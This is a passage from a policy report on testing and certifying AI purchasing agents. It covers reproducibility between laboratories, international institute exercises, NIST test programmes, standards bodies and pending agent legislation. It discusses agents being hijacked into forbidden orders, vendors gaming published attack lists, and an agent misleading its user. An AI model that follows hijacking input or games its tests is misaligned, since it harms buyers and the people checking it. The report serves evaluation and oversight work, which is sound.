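| A | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| C | 17 | 21 | 19 |
| D | 22 | 20 | 21 |
| E | 26 | 26 | 26 |

The differences between first and second runs give a standard deviation of 2 percentage points within a laboratory. The averages vary much more, and after a small correction for the variation between runs, they give a standard deviation of about 6 points between laboratories. A single result from a laboratory picked at random varies for both reasons, so its standard deviation is

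$$s_R = \sqrt{2^2 + 6^2} \approx 6.3$$

The difference between two such results has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single result, and 95% of differences lie within 1.96 of these larger standard deviations. ISO 5725 rounds 1.96 × $\sqrt{2}$ to 2.8, which gives a reproducibility limit of 2.8 × 6.3, or about 18 points. The glove supplier's results of 10% and 25% are only 15 points apart, so they are not good evidence that the agents differ; laboratories A and E were 16 points apart on the same agent.

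More runs would barely help. Even if each laboratory tested the agent often enough to eliminate its own variation, the limit would still be about 17 points because of the 6 points of variation between laboratories. The supplier would do better to have one laboratory test both agents. The limit for two results from the same laboratory is 2.8 × 2, or about 6 points, so a 15-point difference would be clear. This assumes that the laboratory's way of testing affects both agents equally, which may be false if its staff know one of the models well.

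Before results from different laboratories can be compared, someone has to find out why the laboratories disagree and tighten the method. If that reduced the standard deviation between laboratories from 6 points to 2, the limit would fall to about 8.

Five laboratories are too few for a firm estimate of the standard deviation between laboratories, which could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 18 points, so studies of this kind usually involve eight or more. They should also include agents with low, medium and high failure rates, because results for an agent that almost never fails cannot spread by 6 points.

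### What happened when government institutes compared results

In late 2024, the AI institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a small comparison using a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, rather than an agent. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes had used the same general technique, but when they shared their code and logs, they found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which reduced the largest gap from 6.5 points to 1.6.

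On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 when tested by the UK institute, 77.5 by Singapore's and 82.7 by the US institute. The British and American institutes put the uncertainty of their own results at 0.4 and 0.3 points, but their scores differed by more than 9 points. They had deliberately given the model different instructions, so the gap is not a fair estimate of reproducibility under a common method. Still, it shows that a laboratory's own margin of error is a poor guide to what another laboratory would find.

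Seah and colleagues describe the network's third exercise, its first on agents. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests for all the institutes, and the others translated tasks and judged the transcripts. The design could therefore reveal disagreement about scoring, but not how much the institutes' results would have differed if each had run the whole test.

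Annotators often disagreed about how to score the same transcript, and one might see harm where another saw none. Some always chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI models also judged the transcripts and disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, with rates from 15% to 41% in individual languages. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans recorded a failure, but some AI judges recorded a pass.

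An AI judge that disagreed with people in 25% of cases would move the reported failure rate by 25 percentage points if every disagreement went in the same direction. That is more than the reproducibility limit in the invented study. A method that allows an AI judge therefore has to specify the model, its exact instructions, and how many of its verdicts people must check.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two other models on two sets of hacking puzzles. Results on individual tasks often changed between attempts. In the easier set of 79 tasks, each attempted ten times, one model sometimes solved and sometimes failed 45 of the tasks, and the other did so on 39. Results for the whole set were steadier, and the uncertainty barely shrank after about five attempts per task. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate far more than changing the agent's instructions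 or removing one of its tools.

Another finding is difficult to use because the report contradicts itself about which model it applies to. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of only one of the two models. That model is Model E in the statistical analysis but Model F in the list of recommendations. Public comment is partly meant to catch such contradictions before other laboratories rely on the report.

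### NIST's face recognition tests

According to a NIST draft on its AI measurement work, the agency has tested systems that identify people since the late 1960s, starting with fingerprints. Its face recognition tests are among the best examples of a measurement that an industry came to accept.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a round of testing with 127 algorithms. Developers sent NIST their software in compiled form, so NIST could run it but could not see how it worked. NIST ran every algorithm on its own computers through the same interface. The main collection held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, mostly police photographs. The images were sequestered, meaning that developers had no access to them for training or testing (NIST, 2020), so a developer could not raise its score by memorising the test.

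NIST reported two kinds of error separately: missed matches, where the search fails to find a person who is in the database, and false matches, where it returns somebody else. An operator can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance, but the system will then miss more genuine ones. One Microsoft algorithm, searching among 12 million people, ranked the right person first in all but 0.45% of searches. When NIST set the required resemblance so that only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database produced a false match, the same algorithm missed the right person in 15.8% of searches for people who were in it. A detective who looks through a list of candidates can rely on the first figure, but a licensing office that screens thousands of applicants a day needs the second because it lacks the staff to check many false matches.

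Any organisation in the world could take part free of charge. NIST published results under the developers' names and gave them technical feedback between phases, so they could improve their software and submit it again. It also repeated its 2013 test exactly, with 1.6 million people in the database. The best algorithm of 2013 failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches, and the best of 2018 in 0.23%, an eighteenfold improvement. With the strict limit on false matches, the best miss rate fell from 9.7% to 1.6%, a sixfold improvement. At least 28 developers did better in 2018 than the 2013 winner had. NIST reported that a further round found more gains within 2018.

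Grother and colleagues attribute these gains to neural networks, which had replaced older techniques. They also believe that NIST's regular tests encouraged progress. This is plausible, since developers could see how they compared with each other, but there is no comparison with an industry that had the same technology but no such tests.

The 2019 study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images to look for differences between groups of people. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most frequent for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least frequent for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates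 for East Asian faces. A few highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches.

A single accuracy figure would have hidden these differences, and so would the common academic practice of adjusting the required resemblance until false matches are equally frequent, then comparing only missed matches. Real systems almost always use one fixed setting for everyone, so NIST measured both errors that way. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* still lists the two kinds of error separately, and ISO/IEC has since published a standard, 19795-10, on measuring such differences.

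Several features made the tests work. NIST had millions of photographs from government files, already labelled with each person's identity, so scoring required little human judgement. The task stayed the same for years, so NIST could repeat a test exactly. Developers had a reason to take part because buyers read the results. NIST also ran every test itself, so differences between laboratories could not affect the ranking, but outsiders could not repeat the tests on the hidden images.

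Some companies that claimed to do face recognition did not take part in the tests, and neither did most universities. The algorithms tested were prototypes and could differ from the products on sale, so Grother and colleagues advise owners to measure, on their own images, the algorithm they actually use.

### How the standards bodies work, and who is missing

| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | Who is often missing |
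|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Anyone can answer a request for information or comment on a draft | NIST's own staff decide what to change | Operators with nobody free to write comments |
| IETF | Individual engineers, mostly on their employers' time | The chairs of a working group judge whether there is rough consensus | Organisations that use protocols but don't build them |
| ISO/IEC | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | National bodies vote, with one vote per country | Small firms and countries that cannot pay for experts |
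| CEN and CENELEC | Experts from European national bodies | National bodies vote, and larger countries' votes count for more | Small firms; consumer groups and trade unions can take part but have no vote |

NIST begins by asking questions, as in its request for information on agent security, which was open until 9 March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. For its ten practices on incidents, it held a workshop in May and then got feedback from a task group in its AI consortium, ExecutiveGov reports. In its demonstration project on agent identity, NIST passes what it learns from building real systems to standards bodies, according to Biometric Update. This approach suits a new subject because NIST can publish a preliminary answer without winning a vote, although it alone decides which comments to accept.

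An IETF working group discusses a draft in public until its chairs find rough consensus, meaning the group has addressed the serious objections even if some people still disagree. Members give great weight to running code, which is working software that follows the draft. If two teams implement a protocol separately and their programs cannot communicate, the text is probably ambiguous. A hijacking test has no such simple check, because two laboratories can both complete it and report different results, such as 10% and 25%. The IETF writes benchmarking methods for network equipment, but its work on agents mainly concerns messages and credentials.

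ISO/IEC drafts go through a committee and then to national ballots. At the main public stage, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC members must adopt an approved European standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. These procedures give standards authority in many countries, but they encourage vague wording, which lets members with different practices vote for the same text. Vague wording may do little harm in a management standard, but in a test method it makes results vary more between laboratories.

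ISO/IEC's documents on AI testing are mostly general. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report from 2020, gives guidance on testing AI-based systems, and ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, specifies how to measure the performance of software that sorts items into classes. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing more broadly, and one of its planned parts is on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A laboratory that wanted to measure how often a buying agent gets hijacked could take terms from these documents but would have to write the tasks and attacks itself.

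Open procedures attract people from outside the industry. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups supported NIST's work on valid and reproducible tests and offered to help expand it. Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability. But a hospital or a glove supplier doesn't have to take part, and its staff would need time to read a long technical draft, whereas the organisations that build agents can usually spare someone to do it.

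The network of AI institutes has ten members, including the European Union but not China or India, and Kenya is the only member from Africa. The United States is a member but does not appear among the participants in the agent exercise, although the cybersecurity strand used software from CAISI. Members also have national aims. For example, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting practices that "reflect American values" among CAISI's purposes in the network. Such aims could make countries outside the network less willing to accept a shared method, even if the method is sound.

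### NIST's new testbed

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which started in July 2026, uses sequestered data to test a wider range of AI. Some participants provide a task with a dataset that nobody else can see, and others submit models. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's score by name, with its uncertainty, and to expand in four phases to hundreds of tasks. AITE launched with three tests and results for one model, and the timing of later phases depends on how many people take part and how much work NIST can handle.

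The first three tasks, which NIST describes as image analysis, concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. The current results therefore don't help a company choose a buying agent, though future results could help a good deal if NIST added purchasing tasks.

Keeping test data secret will be harder with agents than it was with face recognition software. Face recognition developers gave NIST their software, and NIST ran it on its own machines. With most agents, NIST would have to send every test task to the model provider's computers, and the provider could keep a copy. NIST could require providers to submit their models, but some would refuse. It could instead use each task only once, but that would be expensive.

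Another NIST draft is meant to help organisations build their own evaluations, including for agents, instead of relying on a common test. ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates US standards, describes the draft's four-stage framework, called TEVV-Athlon. The invented company could use it to design tests that closely match its own purchases, which would make the results more relevant to the company but less comparable with anyone else's. NIST acknowledges in its draft on AI measurement that no single method could meaningfully measure all of AI, so common and custom tests probably both have a place.

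The network of institutes has named agents as a priority for its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If every institute independently ran the same agent test, comparing their results would measure the spread between laboratories, which is the figure a buyer most needs.

### Whether to fix tests now

Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now heads the company Axiomatic AI, argues for public, standardised testing tools as soon as possible. He compares AI with chip manufacturing, where a test at the end shows only that a wafer failed, and engineers have to measure at every step to learn where it went wrong while they can still act. He thinks AI testing mostly comes at the end, and wants CAISI to build its tests with engineers who work alongside the developers.

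Taylor also wants the results published. The government already has a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and he proposes that CAISI publish a second tier, starting with biodefence, child safety and the provenance of synthetic material. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading laboratories. Taylor rejects this because it would place measurement inside the institutions being measured.

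One objection to publishing a test is that it shows attackers and developers what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptography settled the matter long ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison supports publishing test methods, but it is weaker for publishing test questions. A cipher is designed to stay secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret, and a test's fixed list of attacks is more like the key.

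Suppose a standard contains 200 published attacks, and 20 of them, or 10%, succeed against an agent. Its vendor blocks the exact wording of 18, which lowers the rate to 1%. When the agent faces 200 new attacks of the same kinds, 18 of them, or 9%, still succeed. The vendor has met the standard without making its customers much safer. A similar weakness appeared without any deliberate gaming in NIST's own hijacking exercise, where a model resisted most of the known attacks but most of the new ones succeeded.

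Standardizing a test early can also lock in the wrong quantity. Before NIST's 2018 round, many researchers measured progress in face recognition with the public collection Labeled Faces in the Wild. Grother and colleagues call it an easy task because it only requires deciding whether two photographs show the same person and tolerates many false matches. A passport office would have learned very little from a standard based on it. NAAIMES warns of a related bias, that evaluators who automate scoring tend to choose things a machine can score. For example, software can easily check whether the buying agent placed a forbidden order, but checking whether the agent misled Dana about why it chose a supplier is much harder, so an early standard would probably leave that out.

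Waiting would also leave buyers relying on figures that vendors produce by their own rules. The objections mostly concern the list of tasks, and much of a method can be settled without it. A standards body could agree on the terms, the scoring rules and the way to report uncertainty now, and have a neutral tester replace the attacks regularly. In its face recognition tests, NIST similarly published the error rates and the software interface but kept the images hidden. If the tester also published some of the attacks, a much higher score on those than on the hidden ones would suggest that the agent's vendor had prepared for the test.

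Replacing the attacks makes results from different years hard to compare, because the new attacks may be more effective. The tester can correct for this by including the same unchanged agent in every round. If that agent's failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, the attacks have become more effective, and a new agent that fails 15% of the time may be better than one that failed 12% of the time a year earlier. The unchanged agent has to remain available for years, so it should use a model whose weights anyone can download. A provider may withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

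## Proving that a product or operator conforms

A glove supplier that takes orders from 5,000 customers' agents cannot test each one, even with a good test method. It has to rely on somebody's statement that an agent meets a standard. Conformity assessment is the work done to support such a statement. How much the supplier should trust the statement depends on who made it, what they examined and what they stand to lose if they are wrong.

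### From self-declaration to accreditation

The cheapest evidence is a self-declaration, the company's own statement that its buying agent meets the standard. The company knows the agent better than anyone, but it also benefits most from a good result. A declaration is more credible if it names the tests, so that others can repeat them, and if lying carries a penalty. Under the False Claims Act, for example, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim to a US federal agency can owe three times the government's loss.

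In a customer audit, a trading partner sends its own staff. The supplier's auditors could watch a stop drill and choose which log entries to inspect. They have no reason to be lenient, but if each of the company's 12 suppliers audited it for two days a year, the company would spend 24 days answering largely the same questions.

Independent certification can replace those visits with a single one. The certifier examines the agent or the company and issues a certificate that all 12 suppliers can read. Most of them will know nothing about the certifier, so an accreditation body checks its competence by reviewing its methods and watching its staff at work. The accreditation body can also have a laboratory test a dummy agent whose failure rate the body already knows. Accreditation bodies in different countries assess one another, which helps a certificate from one country gain acceptance in another.

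Accreditation shows that a laboratory can apply a method competently, but the method itself may be poor. An accredited laboratory could run a set of old, published attacks correctly and still produce a figure that is useless for predicting how well an agent resists new ones.

### What a certificate covers

| What someone certifies | Example | What the glove supplier learns | What it still doesn't know |
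|---|---|---|---|
| A management process | ISO/IEC 42001 | The company assesses its AI risks and assigns responsibility for them | Whether the buying agent stays within its limits |
| A protocol implementation | OpenID certification of login software | The software handled the test messages correctly | Whether the company gives its agents sensible permissions |
| A product | FIPS 140 validation of a cryptographic module | A particular version passed specified tests | Whether the company runs that version and has set it up properly |
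| A person | An examination in AI governance | An employee knew the subject on the day | Whether the employer takes the employee's advice |

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the company writes an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, and explains which of the standard's reference controls it applies. The auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The company chooses the scope, so a valid certificate could cover only the team behind its website chatbot and be irrelevant to the glove supplier.

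Certifying a protocol implementation can be much cheaper. The OpenID Foundation publishes software that sends test messages to a login system and checks the replies. The developer runs the tests, submits the results and signs a declaration that they are accurate. This is still self-declaration, but anyone with the software can repeat the tests.

### How NIST validates cryptographic modules

FIPS 140 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and creates signatures. Federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use modules that NIST and its Canadian partner agency have validated. NIST regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected. Vendors that want federal customers must therefore get their modules validated.

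The vendor first defines the module's boundary and describes its security functions in a public document. It then hires a laboratory approved by NIST's accreditation programme. To test each algorithm, a NIST server supplies inputs for which it has the correct outputs, and the module must return exactly those outputs. An input paired with its correct output is called a test vector. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "abc" begins with ba7816bf on every machine. Some vectors are fixed and public, so developers can check their own work. The server can also generate new ones for the formal test, so a vendor can't pass by storing the answers.

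Among other things, the laboratory also checks whether the module tests itself when it starts and erases keys it no longer needs. At the higher of the four security levels, it checks how well the module resists physical tampering. It then sends a report to the government reviewers, who ask questions about it. The vendor pays the laboratory, but the reviewers decide whether to issue a certificate.

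Laboratory testing finds security flaws in products that vendors considered ready to submit. In an early NIST tally, laboratories had found such flaws in almost half of the modules they tested and about a quarter of the algorithm implementations.

Each certificate names the exact version of the module and the operating environments in which the laboratory tested it. A certificate normally remains active for five years and then moves to a historical list. Agencies can keep using a module on that list in an existing system if they accept the risk, but they should not choose it for a new one.

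Vendors seeking validation have at times waited more than a year for the government review alone. If someone finds a flaw in a module, the vendor can fix it quickly, but the certificate doesn't cover the fixed version. An agency may then have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. NIST has a shorter review for fixes to published vulnerabilities, but it still takes time.

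In 2013, the OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, found that a random number generator in its validated module had passed the tests but could not work in actual use. The project did not fix it because changing a validated module was so expensive. The practical harm was small, since nobody could have been using the generator. In 2017, researchers found a more serious flaw in a chip maker's software, which produced keys that attackers could break. Some of the affected products had FIPS validation, and Estonia had to replace the keys on hundreds of thousands of identity cards.

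Agents would make the version problem worse. If a vendor updated its agent every month and validation took a year, twelve newer versions would exist by the time the certificate arrived.

### Which agent requirements could have fixed tests

Credential checks most resemble cryptography, because the laboratory knows in advance how a system should respond to each valid or faulty token. Tests of the gateway's rules also have exact answers. If Dana must approve any order above $2,000, the gateway should hold an order for $2,001 but not one for $2,000.

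Fixed tests also work well for log formats, because a laboratory that performs known actions can determine in advance what each entry should contain. The laboratory cannot establish that the log will be complete at a customer's site.

Revocation needs two kinds of test. A pass-or-fail test can check whether a system closes the right session after a genuine revocation message and ignores a forged one. A second test measures how long revocation takes. That time depends on each supplier's system, so a certificate could give it only for stated conditions, and the operator would still need to run its own drills.

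Tests of an agent's behaviour under attack have no known correct result to compare against, as a hash check does, and a list of attacks loses its value once vendors prepare for it. A laboratory can still attack an agent and publish the failure rate. The certificate should give that rate as a dated measurement, because a bare "pass" would suggest that the agent will resist attacks nobody has tried. Discovery tools are also difficult to certify, because the share of agents a tool finds depends on the network it searches.

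### A sample statement for the buying agent

A conformance statement for the invented company's agent could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The head office copy and its helpers, ordering from 12 approved suppliers through the gateway; the copies in the other three offices are outside the scope |
| Version | Agent 2.3 and gateway 1.8, each with its hash; a dated model version; the instructions and tool list of 2 November 2026 |
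| Tester | An accredited laboratory that the company hired, using test accounts, 9–20 November 2026 |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027 for the pass results and 28 February 2027 for the hijacking result, unless a listed change voids them sooner |

| Requirement | Test | Result | Changes that void the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway refuses bad credentials | 300 tokens of each of six faulty kinds, and 300 valid tokens | Pass: it refused every faulty token and accepted every valid one | New gateway version or authorisation server |
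| The gateway applies the order limits | 500 orders just above or below a limit | Pass: no errors | New gateway version or rules |
| The log records each order | 300 known orders through the gateway | Pass: 300 complete entries | New gateway version or log format |
| All suppliers refuse orders within six minutes of a decision to stop | 59 drills, including nights and busy periods | Pass: the slowest took 5 minutes 20 seconds | New supplier, new route or longer token lifetime |
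| The agent resists hijacking | 60 tasks with ten new attacks each | No pass mark: it submitted a forbidden order in 9 tasks (15%; 95% interval 7% to 27%), and the gateway refused every one | New model, instructions or tools |

The last column reduces the amount of retesting. When the provider releases a new model, only the hijacking result becomes void, whereas a single certificate for the whole system would lapse with every update. The company still depends on the provider to announce the change.

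Reporting each result separately also makes it harder to hide a weak one. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this agent "passed all four pass-or-fail tests", but a careful buyer would ask for the fifth test's result. The vendor's claim covers one declared agent and doesn't indicate how many undeclared agents the company has.

### What would give agent standards force

A voluntary standard has more force when operators that ignore it lose a contract, access to a market or a legal advantage. The Stop Rogue AI Act would rely on contracts. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, it would require federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Sabin reports that the bill would press contractors to meet the standards when they bid for new contracts, so a contractor in the middle of a long contract might not face that pressure for years.

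The sponsors' summary does not specify whether a contractor could declare its own conformity. The Defense Department long accepted such declarations for 110 NIST requirements on protecting sensitive information, until audits found contractors that had not met all the requirements. Its newer programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, adds outside assessment for some contracts. If the agent bill became law, contracting officers would also have to choose between self-declaration and outside assessment, but with less mature tests.

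#### Warner's certification bodies

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could use the special interfaces of large online platforms. It covers agents that consumers use to shop or manage accounts on those platforms. If a recognised body certified a provider, the law would presume that the provider complied unless others showed otherwise. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

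Under the June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a provider could register by attesting to its own compliance, and the FTC or a certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, although the introduced version may differ. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) presents the certification bodies as a way to speed up vetting. CyberScoop reports that the FTC could not bar platforms from using a provider that fails the standards, but could remove the provider from its list. In setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a single fault that harmed many users could lead to a large fine.

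The draft would have NIST identify or write standards for delegation credentials, agent identity, revocation and records, all of which can be checked with fixed tests. But a certificate would create a presumption about the agent's duties to its user, which include acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and respecting the user's reasonable expectations. A certifier could therefore test the credentials thoroughly but vouch for the agent's prudence with very little evidence.

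The draft's independence rule also has a gap. It excludes a certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, but a body that got 30% from each of three providers would qualify, even though 90% of its revenue came from companies it judges.

#### The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. It would require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own published safety framework. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess whether the framework is good enough. This second assessment is useful because a developer could pass the yearly audit by faithfully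 following a weak framework.

The Commerce Department would license the verification organisations. They would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time. Each report would include any limits the developer had placed on the organisation's access. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

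The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) has sponsors from both parties and is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026). In September, its lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and a possible December vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will take over the committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Obernolte's co-author, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat, so the proposal could return in the new Congress.

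Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification, supports the bill. It takes no money from AI laboratories, so its support is less suspect than a vendor's, although it is obviously attached to its own idea.

#### Auditor rules in California and Illinois

California has gone further than Congress by enacting rules for AI auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) record that both bills became law on 9 September. According to the California State Senate, SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations from 1 January 2027, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that AB 1405 sets up a public register and requires people and organisations that offer or conduct AI audits to join it.

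SB 813 resembles accreditation because it concerns whether a verifier is competent. AB 1405's register mainly helps customers identify auditors, although CIO Dive reports that the law also sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Both laws cover AI systems as well as models, so a Californian verifier could assess the buying agent. But SB 813 is voluntary, and AB 1405 regulates auditors, so demand for audits has to come from other laws or from customers.

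An earlier version of SB 813 would have created two levels, one for meeting California's legal requirements and another for substantially exceeding them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This would have let buyers reward better products, but it would also have required tests that can distinguish good from excellent, and hardly any exist for agent behaviour. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step and that more audit rules are likely to follow.

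Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Saxena, citing Trahan's office, reports that the Illinois law concerns frontier AI and is one of three state safety laws that the FRONTIER Act would bring under federal control. The law is therefore more useful for supervising laboratories than for a company that wants to check a purchasing agent.

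#### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring lists as internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are meant to prevent models from hacking other systems, among other things, so they are relevant to agents even though companies made the promises.

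The signatories plan to meet regularly to establish standards. Until they agree on them, auditors for different companies may test against different standards, and outsiders will not be able to compare the results. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The one-page Accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time", but does not call for immediate legislation.

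#### Harmonised standards in Europe

CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission cites one of these standards, a product that follows it is presumed to conform. An authority can still challenge the product, but it has to show what is wrong.

For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment and signs the declaration. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. A CE mark on an AI product will therefore often be based on the provider's own declaration, though the provider faces legal penalties if it is wrong. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, a rule similar to the one in the last column of the sample statement.

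Whether the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply depends on what a system is for. They can apply to an agent that screens job applicants, but normally not to one that orders gloves. The standards are late, so providers cannot yet rely on a complete set.

#### Private certification

Private certification schemes can operate before any legislation is passed. AIUC, a company that offers insurance for AI agents, has published AIUC-1, a standard specifically for agents, and companies can already buy certification under it. The standard covers subjects such as security, reliability and accountability, and combines a review of a company's controls with adversarial testing of its agent.

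The most promising feature of AIUC's standard is its link to insurance. Whoever pays the claims loses money if the tests are too easy, so they have a reason to want accurate tests that an auditor on a fixed fee lacks. But AIUC, which wrote the standard, also earns more by selling more policies. Several years of claims data would show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

| Scheme | What it mainly reaches | Force at the end of November 2026 |
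|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents that federal agencies and contractors use | None: bill |
| AI AGENT Act | Consumer agents and their providers | None: bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Models and the largest developers | None: bill |
| California's two laws | Auditors of AI systems and models | Enacted; SB 813's framework is voluntary |
| Illinois's audit law | Developers of frontier models | Enacted |
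| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Voluntary promise |
| EU harmonised standards | AI systems, mainly according to their use | Voluntary, with a legal advantage once the Commission cites them |
| AIUC-1 | Individual agents and the companies that offer them | Contract or insurance terms |

None of these schemes would force the invented company to certify its buying agent, as long as it sells nothing to the federal government. A large customer or an insurer is more likely to be the first to demand certification.

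### Weak certificates and who pays for them

Most certifiers depend on fees from the companies they examine, and a strict one may lose clients to a lenient rival. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

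Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that a certifier with a bad reputation cannot sell its certificates, and that accreditation bodies can withdraw its accreditation. They can also cite rules such as the FRONTIER Act's ban on tying an auditor's payment to the result. That rule prevents crude bribery, but the developer still decides whom to hire next year. The Gujarat results suggest that agent schemes should at least have someone other than the original tester repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating fixed tests of credentials and logs would cost very little.

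A certificate can also rest on paperwork. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, whose documents described the approved gel while the company was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. For an agent, the equivalent would be a well-written shutdown procedure that nobody has ever run. Supporters of process certification reply that a product test shows only how the product behaved when it was tested, whereas a good process governs what happens when the model changes the following week. They are right that the company needs both, and an auditor can combine the two by asking for an unannounced stop drill instead of reading the procedure.

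The cost of testing is harder on small firms. If testing an agent costs $60,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers can recover that by charging each $60, but a vendor with ten would have to charge $6,000. The usual answer is for small firms to buy certified components. For example, if a gateway's maker has it validated once, every operator that installs the same version can reuse the result and test only its own settings. Free test software also helps, and a self-declaration may be enough for an agent that can spend only $50 a day.

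The hardest disagreement is about who pays when a certified agent causes a loss. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verification organisations, even careless ones, from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

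The case for this immunity is that few organisations could insure themselves against damage of more than $1 billion, the bill's threshold for catastrophic property loss, so without immunity there might be no verifiers. Verifiers also have a reason to be careful because they could lose their licences. But cancelling a licence does not compensate victims, and a cap on damages or compulsory insurance would have preserved some liability. The argument is weaker still for ordinary agents, because an insurer can easily cover losses such as a wrong order for gloves.

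Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to settle security, logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. A buyer could make the conformance statement part of such a contract and have the supplier promise to deliver the tested version and announce any change that voids a result. The supplier would also agree to pay a set share of the loss if it broke either promise.

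## How long usable standards take

The sample statement for the buying agent refers to requirements and test methods that, for the most part, nobody has written yet. Bills in Congress would set deadlines for writing them, and the time earlier standards took gives some idea of whether those deadlines are realistic.

### What the deadlines add up to

Gottheimer's June amendment would have allowed 180 days for standards, another 120 for proposed purchasing rules and another 180 for guidance to agencies.

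| Step | June amendment | Running total | September bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | 180 days | 180 days | One year |
| Proposed purchasing rules | 120 days | 300 days | No deadline in the sponsors' summary |
| Guidance to agencies | 180 days | 480 days | No deadline in the sponsors' summary |
| Final purchasing rules | None | More than 480 days, in all likelihood | No deadline in the sponsors' summary |

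A proposed rule doesn't bind contractors. The Defense Department proposed its contract rule for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification in August 2024, issued the final version 13 months later, and put it into effect two months after that. At that pace, a purchasing rule under the June amendment would have taken effect about 750 days after enactment.

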